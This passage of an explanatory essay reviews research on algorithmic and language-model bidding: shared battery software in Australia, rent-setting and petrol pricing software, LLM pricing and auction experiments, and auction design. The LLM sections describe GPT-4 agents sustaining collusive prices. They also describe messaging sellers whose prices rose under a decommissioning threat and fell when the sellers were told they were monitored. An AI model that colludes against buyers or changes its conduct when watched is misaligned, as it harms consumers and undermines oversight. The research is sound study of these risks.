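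Eschenbaum measured how closely pairs of batteries moved together within each day, before and after the reform. A correlation of 1 means two batteries moved in perfect step, and 0 means their movements were unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Bid levels, before | Bid levels, after | Timing of bid changes, before | Timing of bid changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
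| Same software, different regions | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Different software, same region | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Batteries with the same software in the same region began changing their bids at more similar times. The correlation between their bid levels stayed the same, while it fell for other pairs of batteries.

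The reform also seems to have helped batteries sell at better times. After it, early-evening offers in the upper price bands responded more strongly to how much energy the region's batteries held. Before the reform, owners could have gained more than $100 by rearranging their energy bids in 13.0% of the sampled cases, compared with 0.9% afterwards.

Some of that improvement may come from better measurement. For the months before the reform, Eschenbaum had to estimate each battery's charge from its metered input and output. For the months after it, published figures allowed the estimate to be corrected every day, so errors were less likely to be mistaken for missed profits. The earlier period also covered only April to June, while the later one ran from July to February. Eschenbaum does not estimate whether the reform raised or lowered the average price.

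### Whose profit does the software maximise?

Bids that move together cannot answer this question, so Eschenbaum looked for profits that owners passed up. The test has five steps:

1. **Value the stored energy.** A model works backwards from 10 p.m. in five-minute steps, comparing the profit from selling now with the expected profit from waiting. It re-estimates price patterns each week from the previous 90 days. Between 3 p.m. and 10 p.m., the typical value ranged from about $38 per MWh, when the battery and its region's other batteries were well charged, to $150 or more when the battery was nearly empty.
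2. **Release some withheld capacity.** The study takes capacity offered just above the clearing price and moves it down to the clearing band. The amount moved is 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant offer.
3. **Clear the market again.** An open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program calculates the new price and output, with all other bids unchanged.
4. **Compare the profits.** The study calculates the change in profit for the owner, including its other batteries in the region, and for other owners using the same software. Both figures include changes in the value of stored energy.
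5. **Find the weight that best explains the bids.** For each conduct parameter from 0 to 1, the study adds that share of the rivals' profit change to the owner's. If the total is still positive, the bidder has passed up a profit that the weight does not explain. The best estimate is the weight that leaves the smallest sum of squared unexplained profits.

Suppose a battery is selling 50 MW at $150 per MWh and holding back another 10 MW. The energy it keeps is worth $130 per MWh later in the evening. Selling that 10 MW as well would lower the price to $149 per MWh.

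Over an hour, the owner would earn $190 on the extra energy and lose $50 on the energy it was already selling, for a net gain of $140. If other owners' batteries with the same software are selling 200 MW, those owners would lose $200. Holding back the extra energy makes sense only if the software counts each dollar of the other owners' profit as worth at least 70 cents (140 / 200).

The general formula is:

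Threshold = owner's gain per MW released / (fall in price per MW released × rivals' output)

Here that is 14 / (0.10 × 200) = 0.70. The threshold falls as the rivals sell more:

| Output of rivals with the same software | Their loss | Threshold for the conduct parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $100 | 1.40 |
| 200 MW | $200 | 0.70 |
| 400 MW | $400 | 0.35 |

In the first row, even software that gave rivals' profits the same weight as the owner's would release the power. If it did not, the reason would probably be a mistake or a cost missing from the calculation.

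### What did the test find?

The test needs at least two owners who use the same software and have capacity near the clearing price. Only Tesla's and Fluence's clients met that condition. Eschenbaum tested 49,481 changes to bids between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., almost all of them in the energy market.

When a provider ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the clearing price, the estimated conduct parameter was at least about 0.75 and usually 1. In this range, the study rejects the hypothesis that the software maximised each owner's profit separately. Below 30%, counting rivals' profits hardly improved the explanation of the bids. Above 70%, there were too few cases with several owners to draw a conclusion.

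An estimate of 1 is less informative than it sounds. Releasing power usually lowers rivals' profits, so giving those profits more weight tends to make the owner's choice to hold power back look more sensible, which pushes the estimate toward its upper limit of 1. When the study randomly reassigned rivals' losses among Tesla's cases, the estimate was still 1.

The improvement in fit is better evidence. For Tesla, counting rivals' losses removed 14% to 28% of the squared unexplained profit, depending on the provider's share. When those losses were randomly reassigned, the reduction rarely exceeded 5%. But even giving rivals' profits full weight left at least 72% unexplained, so joint profit maximisation accounts for only part of what these batteries did.

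Eschenbaum argues that the sudden improvement in fit at 30% points to a genuine threshold, but the improvement does not show that providers below 30% maximise each owner's profit separately. Software that always maximised its clients' joint profit would hold back less when its share was small, because the other clients would have less to lose. A test based on their losses would then find little effect, even though the software's objective had not changed.

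The same reasoning applies to the markets for frequency services, which keep the grid stable from second to second. The test found no sign of joint profit maximisation there, but the tested changes would have cost rivals less than $5 in total, compared with $559,000 in the energy market.

### What else could explain the restraint?

The bids might instead reflect owners' gains from high prices through contracts or other power stations. To check this, Eschenbaum replaced the rivals that shared the battery's software with 500 placebo groups of batteries that used other software. Each group matched the original rivals in number and capacity, and its batteries were also near the clearing price. None of the groups explained the bids as well as the original rivals did.

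This is the strongest evidence that the shared software matters, but shared forecasting errors might also explain it. Batteries with the same software have the same errors, while the placebo batteries do not. If those errors made one client hold back just when the others were selling heavily, the result could look like bidding to protect the others' profits.

Bad luck could also look like restraint in this test, because it values each change at the price that actually occurred. If that explained the result, the effect would be strongest for bids submitted long before the auction, when bidders knew least about the price. Instead, the study found that it was strongest for bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch and disappeared for those submitted more than an hour ahead.

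Hidden costs are harder to dismiss. An extra cost of $8 to $28 per MWh, depending on Fluence's share of capacity, would explain its bids as well as concern for rivals does. Eschenbaum compares these figures with $11, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy under different computational settings. That figure measures numerical precision, not the cost of running a battery. The model appears to allow only about $1 per MWh for wear, so warranty limits or an owner's caution could plausibly account for some of the extra cost.

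For Tesla, the required cost was $16 per MWh in one range of provider share and $59 in another. In the other two ranges, no cost per MWh was high enough. Eschenbaum treats this as decisive, but it also means that most of the squared unexplained profit in those two ranges came from changes that did not make the battery sell more energy. That gain must have come from another source, such as the owner's other batteries or an error in the model.

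Matching batteries to software adds more uncertainty. Half of Tesla's 14 assignments are only "probable", usually because the site has Tesla hardware and Tesla normally supplies software with it. The study also has no data on whether owners changed provider during the period. It tested only 15,882 of the 433,224 evening observations of Tesla's and Fluence's batteries, because most did not meet its conditions.

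### How much did consumers pay?

To estimate the cost, Eschenbaum takes the change that would have earned each owner the most and calculates how much it would have lowered the regional price. The median reduction would have been $1.28 per MWh, and the average $2.70, or about 2% of the mean price in the tested intervals. In the top tenth of cases, the price would have fallen by more than $6.

The study multiplies these differences by regional demand and scales the result up to all comparable evening intervals. This gives $5.5 million a year, of which $3.1 million comes from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's.

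Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative because the study changes one battery's bid at a time, and batteries that coordinate could withhold more. The study also leaves out six days with prolonged extreme prices. The battery fleet is growing quickly.

Other choices could make the estimate too high:

- It includes price differences from all the profits owners passed up at the relevant provider shares, even those that concern for rivals cannot explain.
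- When several batteries could have lowered the price in the same interval, it uses the largest reduction.
- It assumes that other bidders would not respond.
- It ignores the effect on later prices, although energy that a battery sells at six o'clock is no longer available at eight.

The $5.5 million is therefore a rough indication of scale, not a lower limit. It also doesn't measure the software's total effect on prices. The software was already widespread when the data began, so the study compares the bids with what separate profit maximisation would have produced, not with bids written by people. The software may lower prices overall by charging and discharging batteries at better times.

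### Did the software learn to do this?

Nothing in the data shows that it did. Eschenbaum did not have access to either company's code and did not test for the punishments that sustained high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. A program could produce the same bids by optimising all its clients' batteries as one fleet, with no learning or threats.

A provider may have a financial reason to do so. Eschenbaum describes revenue sharing as Tesla's standard arrangement for Autobidder. A company that receives a share of every client's revenue earns more when its clients' combined revenue rises, even if one client loses a sale. The study has no evidence that Tesla or Fluence designed its software to act on this incentive.

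Abada and Lambin found that simulated batteries held back because they explored too little. But more exploration would not help if the software's objective included other owners' profits.

### Do batteries elsewhere hold back too?

Battery operators in California also ask high prices for much of the day, but the public data do not show why. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined bids from July 2023 to October 2024. The grid operator publishes only totals for all batteries, so the study could not compare owners or software providers.

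California requires battery owners to offer their full capacity, but owners can still price it too high to sell. Their average offer to discharge in the real-time market was usually about $200 per megawatt but fell sharply in the late evening. Ma and colleagues compared these offers with the bids that would have been best for an owner who knew every future price and could not affect any of them. On most days, the lowest offers were close to that benchmark and the rest were well above it.

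Real owners do not know future prices, so some of the gap may be reasonable caution. The study also found that the difference between the prices at which batteries offered to discharge and to charge was larger on days with price spikes. High offers may have caused the spikes, or owners may have expected high prices and saved energy for them.

On one August day, batteries held back power in a way that looks more like a mistake than an exercise of market power. The price spiked between about 4 p.m. and 5 p.m., but the average discharge offer fell only from about $575 to $550, and batteries supplied less than 500 MW. They supplied more than 2,500 MW between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., when prices had fallen to around $100, and missed the best prices of the evening. Consumers still paid more during the spike, so poor bidding can cost them money even when the bidder gains nothing.

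Eschenbaum describes the Australian study as the first evidence on how shared bidding algorithms affect competition. No comparable test appears to exist for Texas, Britain or Germany. Texas would be an obvious place for one, since its battery capacity almost tripled between early 2023 and July 2025, to 14.1 GW.

### What happened when petrol stations adopted pricing software?

Better evidence on adoption comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

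In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary written before the study was published, coauthors Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. These figures replace the 9% and 28% in Assad's earlier working paper. A given percentage increase in margins raises pump prices by a smaller percentage. If the margin were a tenth of the pump price, a 15% increase in the margin would raise the price by 1.5%.

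The researchers had no list of adopters, so they looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: the number of price changes each day, the speed of its response to competitors, and its responses to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

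Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect margins to rise. The study therefore used the brand's decision to adopt, measured by how many of its stations had done so, to predict whether a particular station would. This helps only if the brand's decision does not reflect conditions at that station.

Stations with no local rivals are a useful comparison because they have nobody to collude with. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, these stations' margins should have risen too. Where every station in a market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase immediately. Matching cuts quickly makes undercutting less profitable, as in the simulated pricing markets.

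This evidence is partly circular, since a faster response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adopters, but the circularity does not explain why the change applied only to price cuts. Clark and Ershov also note that nobody could observe which software each station used. The higher margins could therefore come from separate programs reacting to each other or from one program advising several stations.

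Fast pricing software can affect competition even if it follows a simple rule and does no learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) examines how five online retailers priced allergy drugs. The fastest retailers could change prices within an hour and reacted quickly to slower rivals. A retailer that updated its prices once a day charged 10% more than the fastest one for the same products. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will soon respond.

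### Did shared software raise American rents?

The closest parallel to the Australian batteries is rental housing in the United States, where many landlords use the same software to set rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) covers apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Until 2017, the two dominant rent-setting programs were YieldStar, owned by the software company RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), owned by Rainmaker.

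During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used rent-setting software charged less than similar landlords who did not, and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software seems to have helped landlords respond to changes in demand, much as better information helped Australian batteries respond to scarcity.

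Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. A program's users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more landlords used the same program. Use of the other program had no significant effect.

Higher costs could also produce high rents and low occupancy, so the study tested the landlords' conduct directly. It estimated how many tenants would move if rents rose, then calculated the rents that would maximise each landlord's own profit or all users' combined profit. Actual rents fitted joint profit maximisation better among landlords using the same program, but not between users of rival programs. This resembles the Australian placebo result, although the method depends on a model of tenants' choices instead of an exact copy of the clearing rules.

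In December 2017 RealPage bought LRO, a rival rent-pricing program, which gave it more than 95% of the landlords who used such software. A test found no significant evidence that landlords using LRO and those using RealPage's existing software began to maximise profits together after the purchase. RealPage says it kept the programs' databases separate, which could explain the result.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint profit maximisation added $25 a month to the average rent in affected apartments. For 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.3 billion a year, slightly below the $1.5 billion the paper states. The Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases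 Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC.

Landlords' limited spare capacity may help explain why the lower figure is so modest. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, according to a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. The two landlords already compete only weakly, so they gain little by coordinating. The same is true of power plants in a shortage, when an indispensable supplier can raise the price without its rivals' help.

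Researchers also disagree about what a test of joint profit can prove. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit. They are developing a model to separate this effect from collusion. Batteries with shared software raise the same problem, because the program that could coordinate their bids also supplies their forecasts.

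## Do language models bid differently from other algorithms?

A language model can start bidding without any practice in the market. It has already been trained on a vast amount of text, probably including textbooks on auctions and competition, and its owner sets its goal in ordinary words. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs typically took about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, while the language models in the experiments below had at most 300. But the owner's choice of words also affects how the model bids, sometimes in ways the owner would not expect.

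### High prices within 300 rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of language-model agents into Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, where the static equilibrium price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.93. In each round, each agent received its cost, its own past sales and profits, and both sellers' past prices, then wrote notes for the next round and chose a price. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but did not mention cooperation or reveal that its rival was a program.

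The researchers used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. They ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. The "profit" prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The "undercutting" prompt encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

Prices ended above the static equilibrium with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the sellers captured about 55% of the gap between the equilibrium profit and the maximum joint profit. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, and the sellers captured most of the gap. When asked whether undercutting would sell more, agents with the profit prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they already had the information in the undercutting prompt.

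The agents' notes offer a partial explanation, since agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the sessions, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising against a price war, and let it choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the monopoly markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the agent's other notes in both tests, so the opposite results must come largely from the inserted sentences.

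It is less clear that the agents punished price cuts. With the profit prompt, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next round. The study describes this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the response looks too weak to deter price cuts. By the market's demand formula, two sellers that both charge 1.80 earn 0.327 each per round. If one moved to 1.60 and stayed there, the average response would lower its rival's price only to about 1.76, and the seller charging 1.60 would earn 0.347 per round.

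These averages come from price changes in ordinary play, and an agent might react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut. The forced deviation described earlier would show whether it does. Without that test, it remains possible that the agents missed a profitable price cut.

Telling agents to prefer earlier profits also had little effect. Adding this instruction to a version of the undercutting prompt left the average price at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The instruction evidently does not work like a discount factor, since reducing the weight on future profit removed most of the collusion in the Q-learning experiment.

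The researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the profit gap, compared with 85% for Calvano and colleagues' two Q-learners. Prices were therefore still high after two years of progress in the models, although the sellers gained less from them.

### One sentence in an auction

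Prompt wording also mattered in a repeated first-price auction where two GPT-4 agents bid for a single item they valued equally. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits, and the other included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, and both prompts set the highest long-run profit as the goal.

| Reminder in the prompt | Average profit per agent, as a share of the item's value | Seller's revenue, as a share of the item's value |
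|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | 11.5% | 77% |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% | 99% |

The revenue figures follow from the profits, because the item is worth the same to both agents. In the static equilibrium, both agents bid the item's full value or within about a cent of it.

After each auction, the agents learned what bid would have been enough to win. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, similar information brought Q-learners' bids close to equilibrium. The bids of GPT-4 agents with the first reminder did not get that close, so publishing the winning bid may not work reliably as a remedy when language models bid. The evidence is thin, with 12 sessions per prompt and no repeat on a newer model.

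### Is a rising electricity price a sign of collusion?

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated a local market for solar power. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded in a double auction, in which both sides submit prices. Outside the auction, buyers could buy from the utility at 20 cents per kWh, and sellers could sell to it at 10. All trades in a round had the same price, halfway between the lowest accepted bid and the highest accepted offer.

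When GPT-5-mini bid on behalf of all 20 households, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds and had not levelled off. With an epsilon-greedy learner, which usually repeats the price with the best record and sometimes tries another at random, the price settled at about 16.5 cents. Lotfi and colleagues give the Nash equilibrium as 15 cents and conclude that the language-model sellers exploited the fact that the buyers' alternative was expensive.

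But 15 cents is only the midpoint between 10 and 20. The simulation balances supply and demand, so everybody trades if every buyer bids 18 cents and every seller asks 18. A buyer who bids less fails to trade and loses a 2-cent saving, and a seller who asks more loses an 8-cent gain. Nobody can get a better price by changing only their own bid or ask, so 18 is an equilibrium. The same argument works for any price between 10 and 20.

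All these prices are competitive too, because supply would equal demand at any of them if the buyers honestly bid 20 and the sellers honestly offered 10. The rise from 14 to 18 moved money from buyers to sellers, but it is not evidence of collusion or even of market power. Adding an eleventh seller would make the test more informative, because one seller would be left out and competition should push the price towards 10. If the price still stayed near 18, that would need explaining.

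The language model's faster start is better established. It traded more than the epsilon-greedy learner for about the first 40 rounds. When the researchers raised both outside prices by 7 cents after training, the epsilon-greedy learner did worse than random bidding, while the language model did about as well as before. But this test favored the language model and the random bidders. The language model's prompt stated the new outside prices, and the random bidders' range moved with them, so only the epsilon-greedy learner had to discover the change.

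### Language-model sellers that can talk to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) looked directly for collusion. Five sellers valued a unit at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. Each could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. They treat $90 as the competitive price, but this is another midpoint, and any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are still useful. All the sellers in the table used GPT-4.1.

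| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages allowed, with a warning that they are monitored | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages allowed, with pressure from management for high margins | $96.26 | $378 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their offers became more alike. Sellers that could not exchange messages asked for no more than $90 after the first 10 rounds. Management pressure, including a threat to decommission the agent, had the largest effect on prices.

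The sellers were not an effective cartel. If all five had sold a unit at $90 in every round, they would have earned $1,500. Judging by their profits, they made roughly 43 of a possible 150 sales with messages and about 80 without. The profit estimates are imprecise, but the sellers seem to have coordinated on asking for higher prices without noticing how many sales they lost as a result.

Even without messages, language models can trade badly in a double auction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat a 1962 experiment by Smith in which people traded over five rounds. The 11 buyers had different values and the 11 sellers had different costs, chosen so that the only competitive price was $2.00, with six trades at that price. The table gives each model's results for the last round, averaged over ten runs.

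| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The models mostly improved their offers one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, so many rounds ended before profitable trades took place. Longer rounds might have allowed more of these trades.

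Agrawal and colleagues count one-cent price cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal of tacit collusion. Struski and colleagues warn against that interpretation, and against treating every price above the competitive level as collusive, because nobody has established how language models trade when they are not colluding. Their results support the warning, since prices ended above $2.00 with two of the models and below $2.00 with the third, a pattern that is hard to explain by collusion among sellers.

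### Do language models follow auction theory?

In a second-price auction for one item, bidding the item's value is always best. An ascending clock auction can apply the same payment rule. Each bidder chooses whether to stay or drop out as the price rises, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the previous bidder dropped out. The best strategy is then to stay until the price reaches the item's value.

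*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in sealed and clock auctions, with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too little in the sealed auctions and bid closer to their values in the clock auctions.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
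| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

GPT-4o's bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. The models' written plans may explain why, since they often recommended bidding slightly below value to leave a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

Explaining to the four models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their opponents' bids, which do not affect the best bid, increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

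Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. They estimated the human figures from published laboratory results.

| Sealed-bid auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
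| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

When bidders have different estimates of a common value, the most optimistic one tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini still made large errors in these auctions, although the sample was only 30 bids per format. It also produced no usable bids in the clock auctions, because it stated the best strategy instead of completing the step-by-step procedure.

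Zhu and colleagues also ran their sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average error was $0.03. When the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's error rose to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT models were unaffected. In many of these auctions, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, which was the wrong format. More capable models can therefore still be affected by wording, and their ability can make the resulting mistakes look well argued.

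None of the experiments in this section used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Newer models may well avoid some of these mistakes, but better reasoning could also make them better at coordinating.

### Competing against people

Language models would probably enter real auctions alongside people and conventional software. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) studies this situation in common-value auctions with ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents. When their estimates were high, the agents bid too aggressively and suffered the winner's curse, though feedback from past auctions made the curse less severe.

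The study also finds that the equilibrium strategy, which assumes that rivals follow it too, may not be the best reply to such opponents. When rivals bid too much, winning is an even stronger sign that the winner's own estimate was too high. This could matter for government bonds, whose resale value is similar for every dealer. However, the experiment used simulated bidders and equilibrium strategies in place of people, so how real traders would adapt to language models remains untested.

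### Would a language model hold back on the second unit?

No published experiment appears to measure demand reduction by language models in a uniform-price auction. *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, an early study with GPT-4, included multi-unit auctions with three ways of submitting bids, but it focused on the bid format. In *Market-Bench* (2026), language-model retailers buy stock in multi-unit first-price auctions. The paper rejects second-price auctions as too easy, because truthful bidding would be optimal. Truthful bidding is optimal for buyers who want one unit, but buyers who want more can profit from demand reduction.

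The single-item experiments may therefore be a poor guide to multi-unit auctions. The sentence that improved bids in Zhu and colleagues' auctions would mislead a buyer of two units under the first-rejected-bid rule, because the buyer's losing bid for the second unit can set the price of the first. A model that applied single-item reasoning to both units would bid its true value for each and give up profit, while one that accounted for this effect could reduce its demand from the first auction onward.

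A small experiment could test this. A researcher could have a model bid for two units against a fixed distribution of rival bids, then vary the wording of the rules. The best bid schedule would be easy to calculate, and because the rival bids would not react, a low second bid could not be an attempt at collusion. The researcher could then run the same prompts with several language models bidding against each other to see whether they settle on lower prices than each would choose alone.

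## Which auction designs hold up when the bidders are algorithms?

Bidding programs can cost an auctioneer money in three ways. One program may hold back units to move the price in its owner's favour. Several may sustain a bad price because each bids according to how the others are likely to react. Or the programs may bid badly while they learn, which can take months. A rule that stops one of these problems may do nothing about the others, or make them worse.

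### Why is collusion easier under uniform pricing?

In the earlier electricity example, one seller's low offer protected a high uniform price at no cost to that seller. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) shows that such offers also make collusion easier when the same sellers bid against each other repeatedly.

Suppose two sellers can each produce up to 4 units at no cost, and buyers take 10 − P units at a price of P. The sellers' joint profit is highest at a price of 5, when they sell 5 units and earn 25 in total. The table shows what each seller would gain in a single auction by deviating from this outcome.

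| | Pay-as-bid: both offer at 5 | Uniform price: the seller offering at 5 | Uniform price: the seller offering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Profit | 12.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most it could earn by cheating | 20 | 9 | 20 |
| Gain from cheating | 7.5 | 4 | 0 |

Under pay-as-bid, both sellers have to offer at 5 to receive 5. Either can lower its offer slightly, sell all 4 of its units and earn almost 20. Under uniform pricing, one seller offers at 2 and still receives 5. It already sells all its units, so it gains nothing by cheating. The other sells only 1 unit, for a profit of 5. Undercutting the offer of 2 would earn it just 8, and its best alternative is to offer at 3 and sell 3 units, for a profit of 9. If the sellers swap roles in each auction, both still average 12.5.

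If cheating ends the collusion, each seller then earns 9 per auction, which is its profit in the symmetric one-off equilibrium. Under pay-as-bid, continuing to collude is then worthwhile only if a seller values profit in the next auction at least 68% as much as profit in this one, because (20 − 12.5) / (20 − 9) = 0.68. Under uniform pricing, 36% is enough, because (9 − 5) / (20 − 9) = 0.36.

Fabra proves that two equal sellers can always sustain at least as much profit under uniform pricing, and more if their capacities are not too large relative to demand and they are not too patient. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* reaches a similar conclusion for larger groups of equal sellers that can also choose how much to offer, though these sellers may have to withhold capacity to keep the monopoly price.

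How much the format matters depends on how often the auctions take place. A company values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so two sellers in a daily electricity auction would pass both tests easily. The format should matter more when auctions are rare, when there are many sellers, or when cheating takes a long time to detect.

The theorem also doesn't show whether learning programs would discover the alternating pattern. In the Q-learning comparisons that Caragiannis and colleagues cite, prices were higher under uniform pricing, but market power could also explain that.

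### What does pay-as-bid cost?

When Fabra wrote, England and Wales had just switched their electricity market from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid. The regulators argued that uniform pricing was easier to manipulate. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the worst equilibrium under pay-as-bid is never more expensive than the worst under uniform pricing, which supports the regulators' view for one-off auctions.

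The theorem uses two prices for each seller. The upper price is what the seller would choose if its rivals offered at about cost. The lower price is the one at which selling its full capacity would earn the same profit. In the earlier example of two 100 MW plants and 150 MW of demand, these prices are $1,000 and $510. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that pay-as-bid equilibrium prices stay between the highest of the sellers' lower prices, give or take one price step, and the highest of their upper prices. Uniform pricing always has an equilibrium at or above the top of that range.

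They also prove that no payment rule beats either format in every market. A rule would do so only if its most expensive equilibrium never cost more than the format's cheapest one.

The European Commission, which Caragiannis and colleagues quote, argues against pay-as-bid because producers would offer at the clearing price they expect instead of at their costs. Some would guess wrong, and higher-cost plants would then run in place of cheaper ones.

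Suppose a pay-as-bid market needs another 100 MWh. A wind farm can supply it for nothing, and a gas plant for $40 per MWh. Both expect a clearing price of about $60, so the wind farm offers at $58 and the gas plant at $57. The operator accepts the gas plant's offer, and the plant burns $4,000 of fuel while the wind turbines stand idle. Under uniform pricing, a wind farm too small to move the price could offer at zero and still receive the clearing price.

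Having to guess also gives sellers a reason to buy forecasting software. If most small sellers bought their forecasts from the same few providers, the sellers' errors would no longer cancel out, as in Eschenbaum's model of Australian batteries. Nobody appears to have tested this argument by comparing software use under the two formats.

Pay-as-bid can also leave a program with no best bid to learn. *Nash equilibria of the pay-as-bid auction with K-Lipschitz supply functions* (Vanelli, Como and Fagnani, 2023) studies companies that offer a continuous curve of quantities at rising prices. A company is paid less than the clearing price for every unit it offers below that price, so it wants to offer nothing until just below the clearing price and then everything at once. It could always earn more by choosing a steeper curve.

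An equilibrium does exist if the auctioneer limits how much quantity a company can add for each unit increase in price. In a four-company example, tighter limits led to higher clearing prices, from 7.28 with a limit of 1,000 units to 7.57 with a limit of 10 and 7.79 with a limit of 5. Real auctions allow stepwise offers, and Vanelli and colleagues point out that an equilibrium may not exist with those.

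Several kinds of buyer also learn more slowly under pay-as-bid than under the first-rejected-bid rule, as explained earlier.

### Does it help to let the last accepted bid set the price?

Under the last-accepted-bid rule, the lowest winning bid sets the price, so high bids meant to keep the price low can raise what buyers pay. Brânzei and colleagues suggest that the rule may therefore be the better choice for high-stakes sales such as carbon permits. The guarantee against near-zero prices holds only if enough bidders want all the units.

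The choice of rule also matters less when bids are for large blocks. In the Faroe Islands' 2016 quota auction, the three established companies' bids would have given a price of 2.03 kroner under either rule, because one large bid was both the last accepted and the first rejected.

Nor does the rule prevent collusion in repeated auctions. Fabra's sellers collude under exactly this rule, because the highest accepted offer sets their price.

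The main drawback is that buyers who want only one unit can no longer simply bid their value and have to estimate how far below it they can safely bid.

### Can the auctioneer adjust the quantity?

Crank-handle bids like those in the Faroe Islands keep the price low only if the buyers know how much is for sale. Brânzei and colleagues mention randomizing the supply as a remedy, and the study of the Faroese auctions also discusses it.

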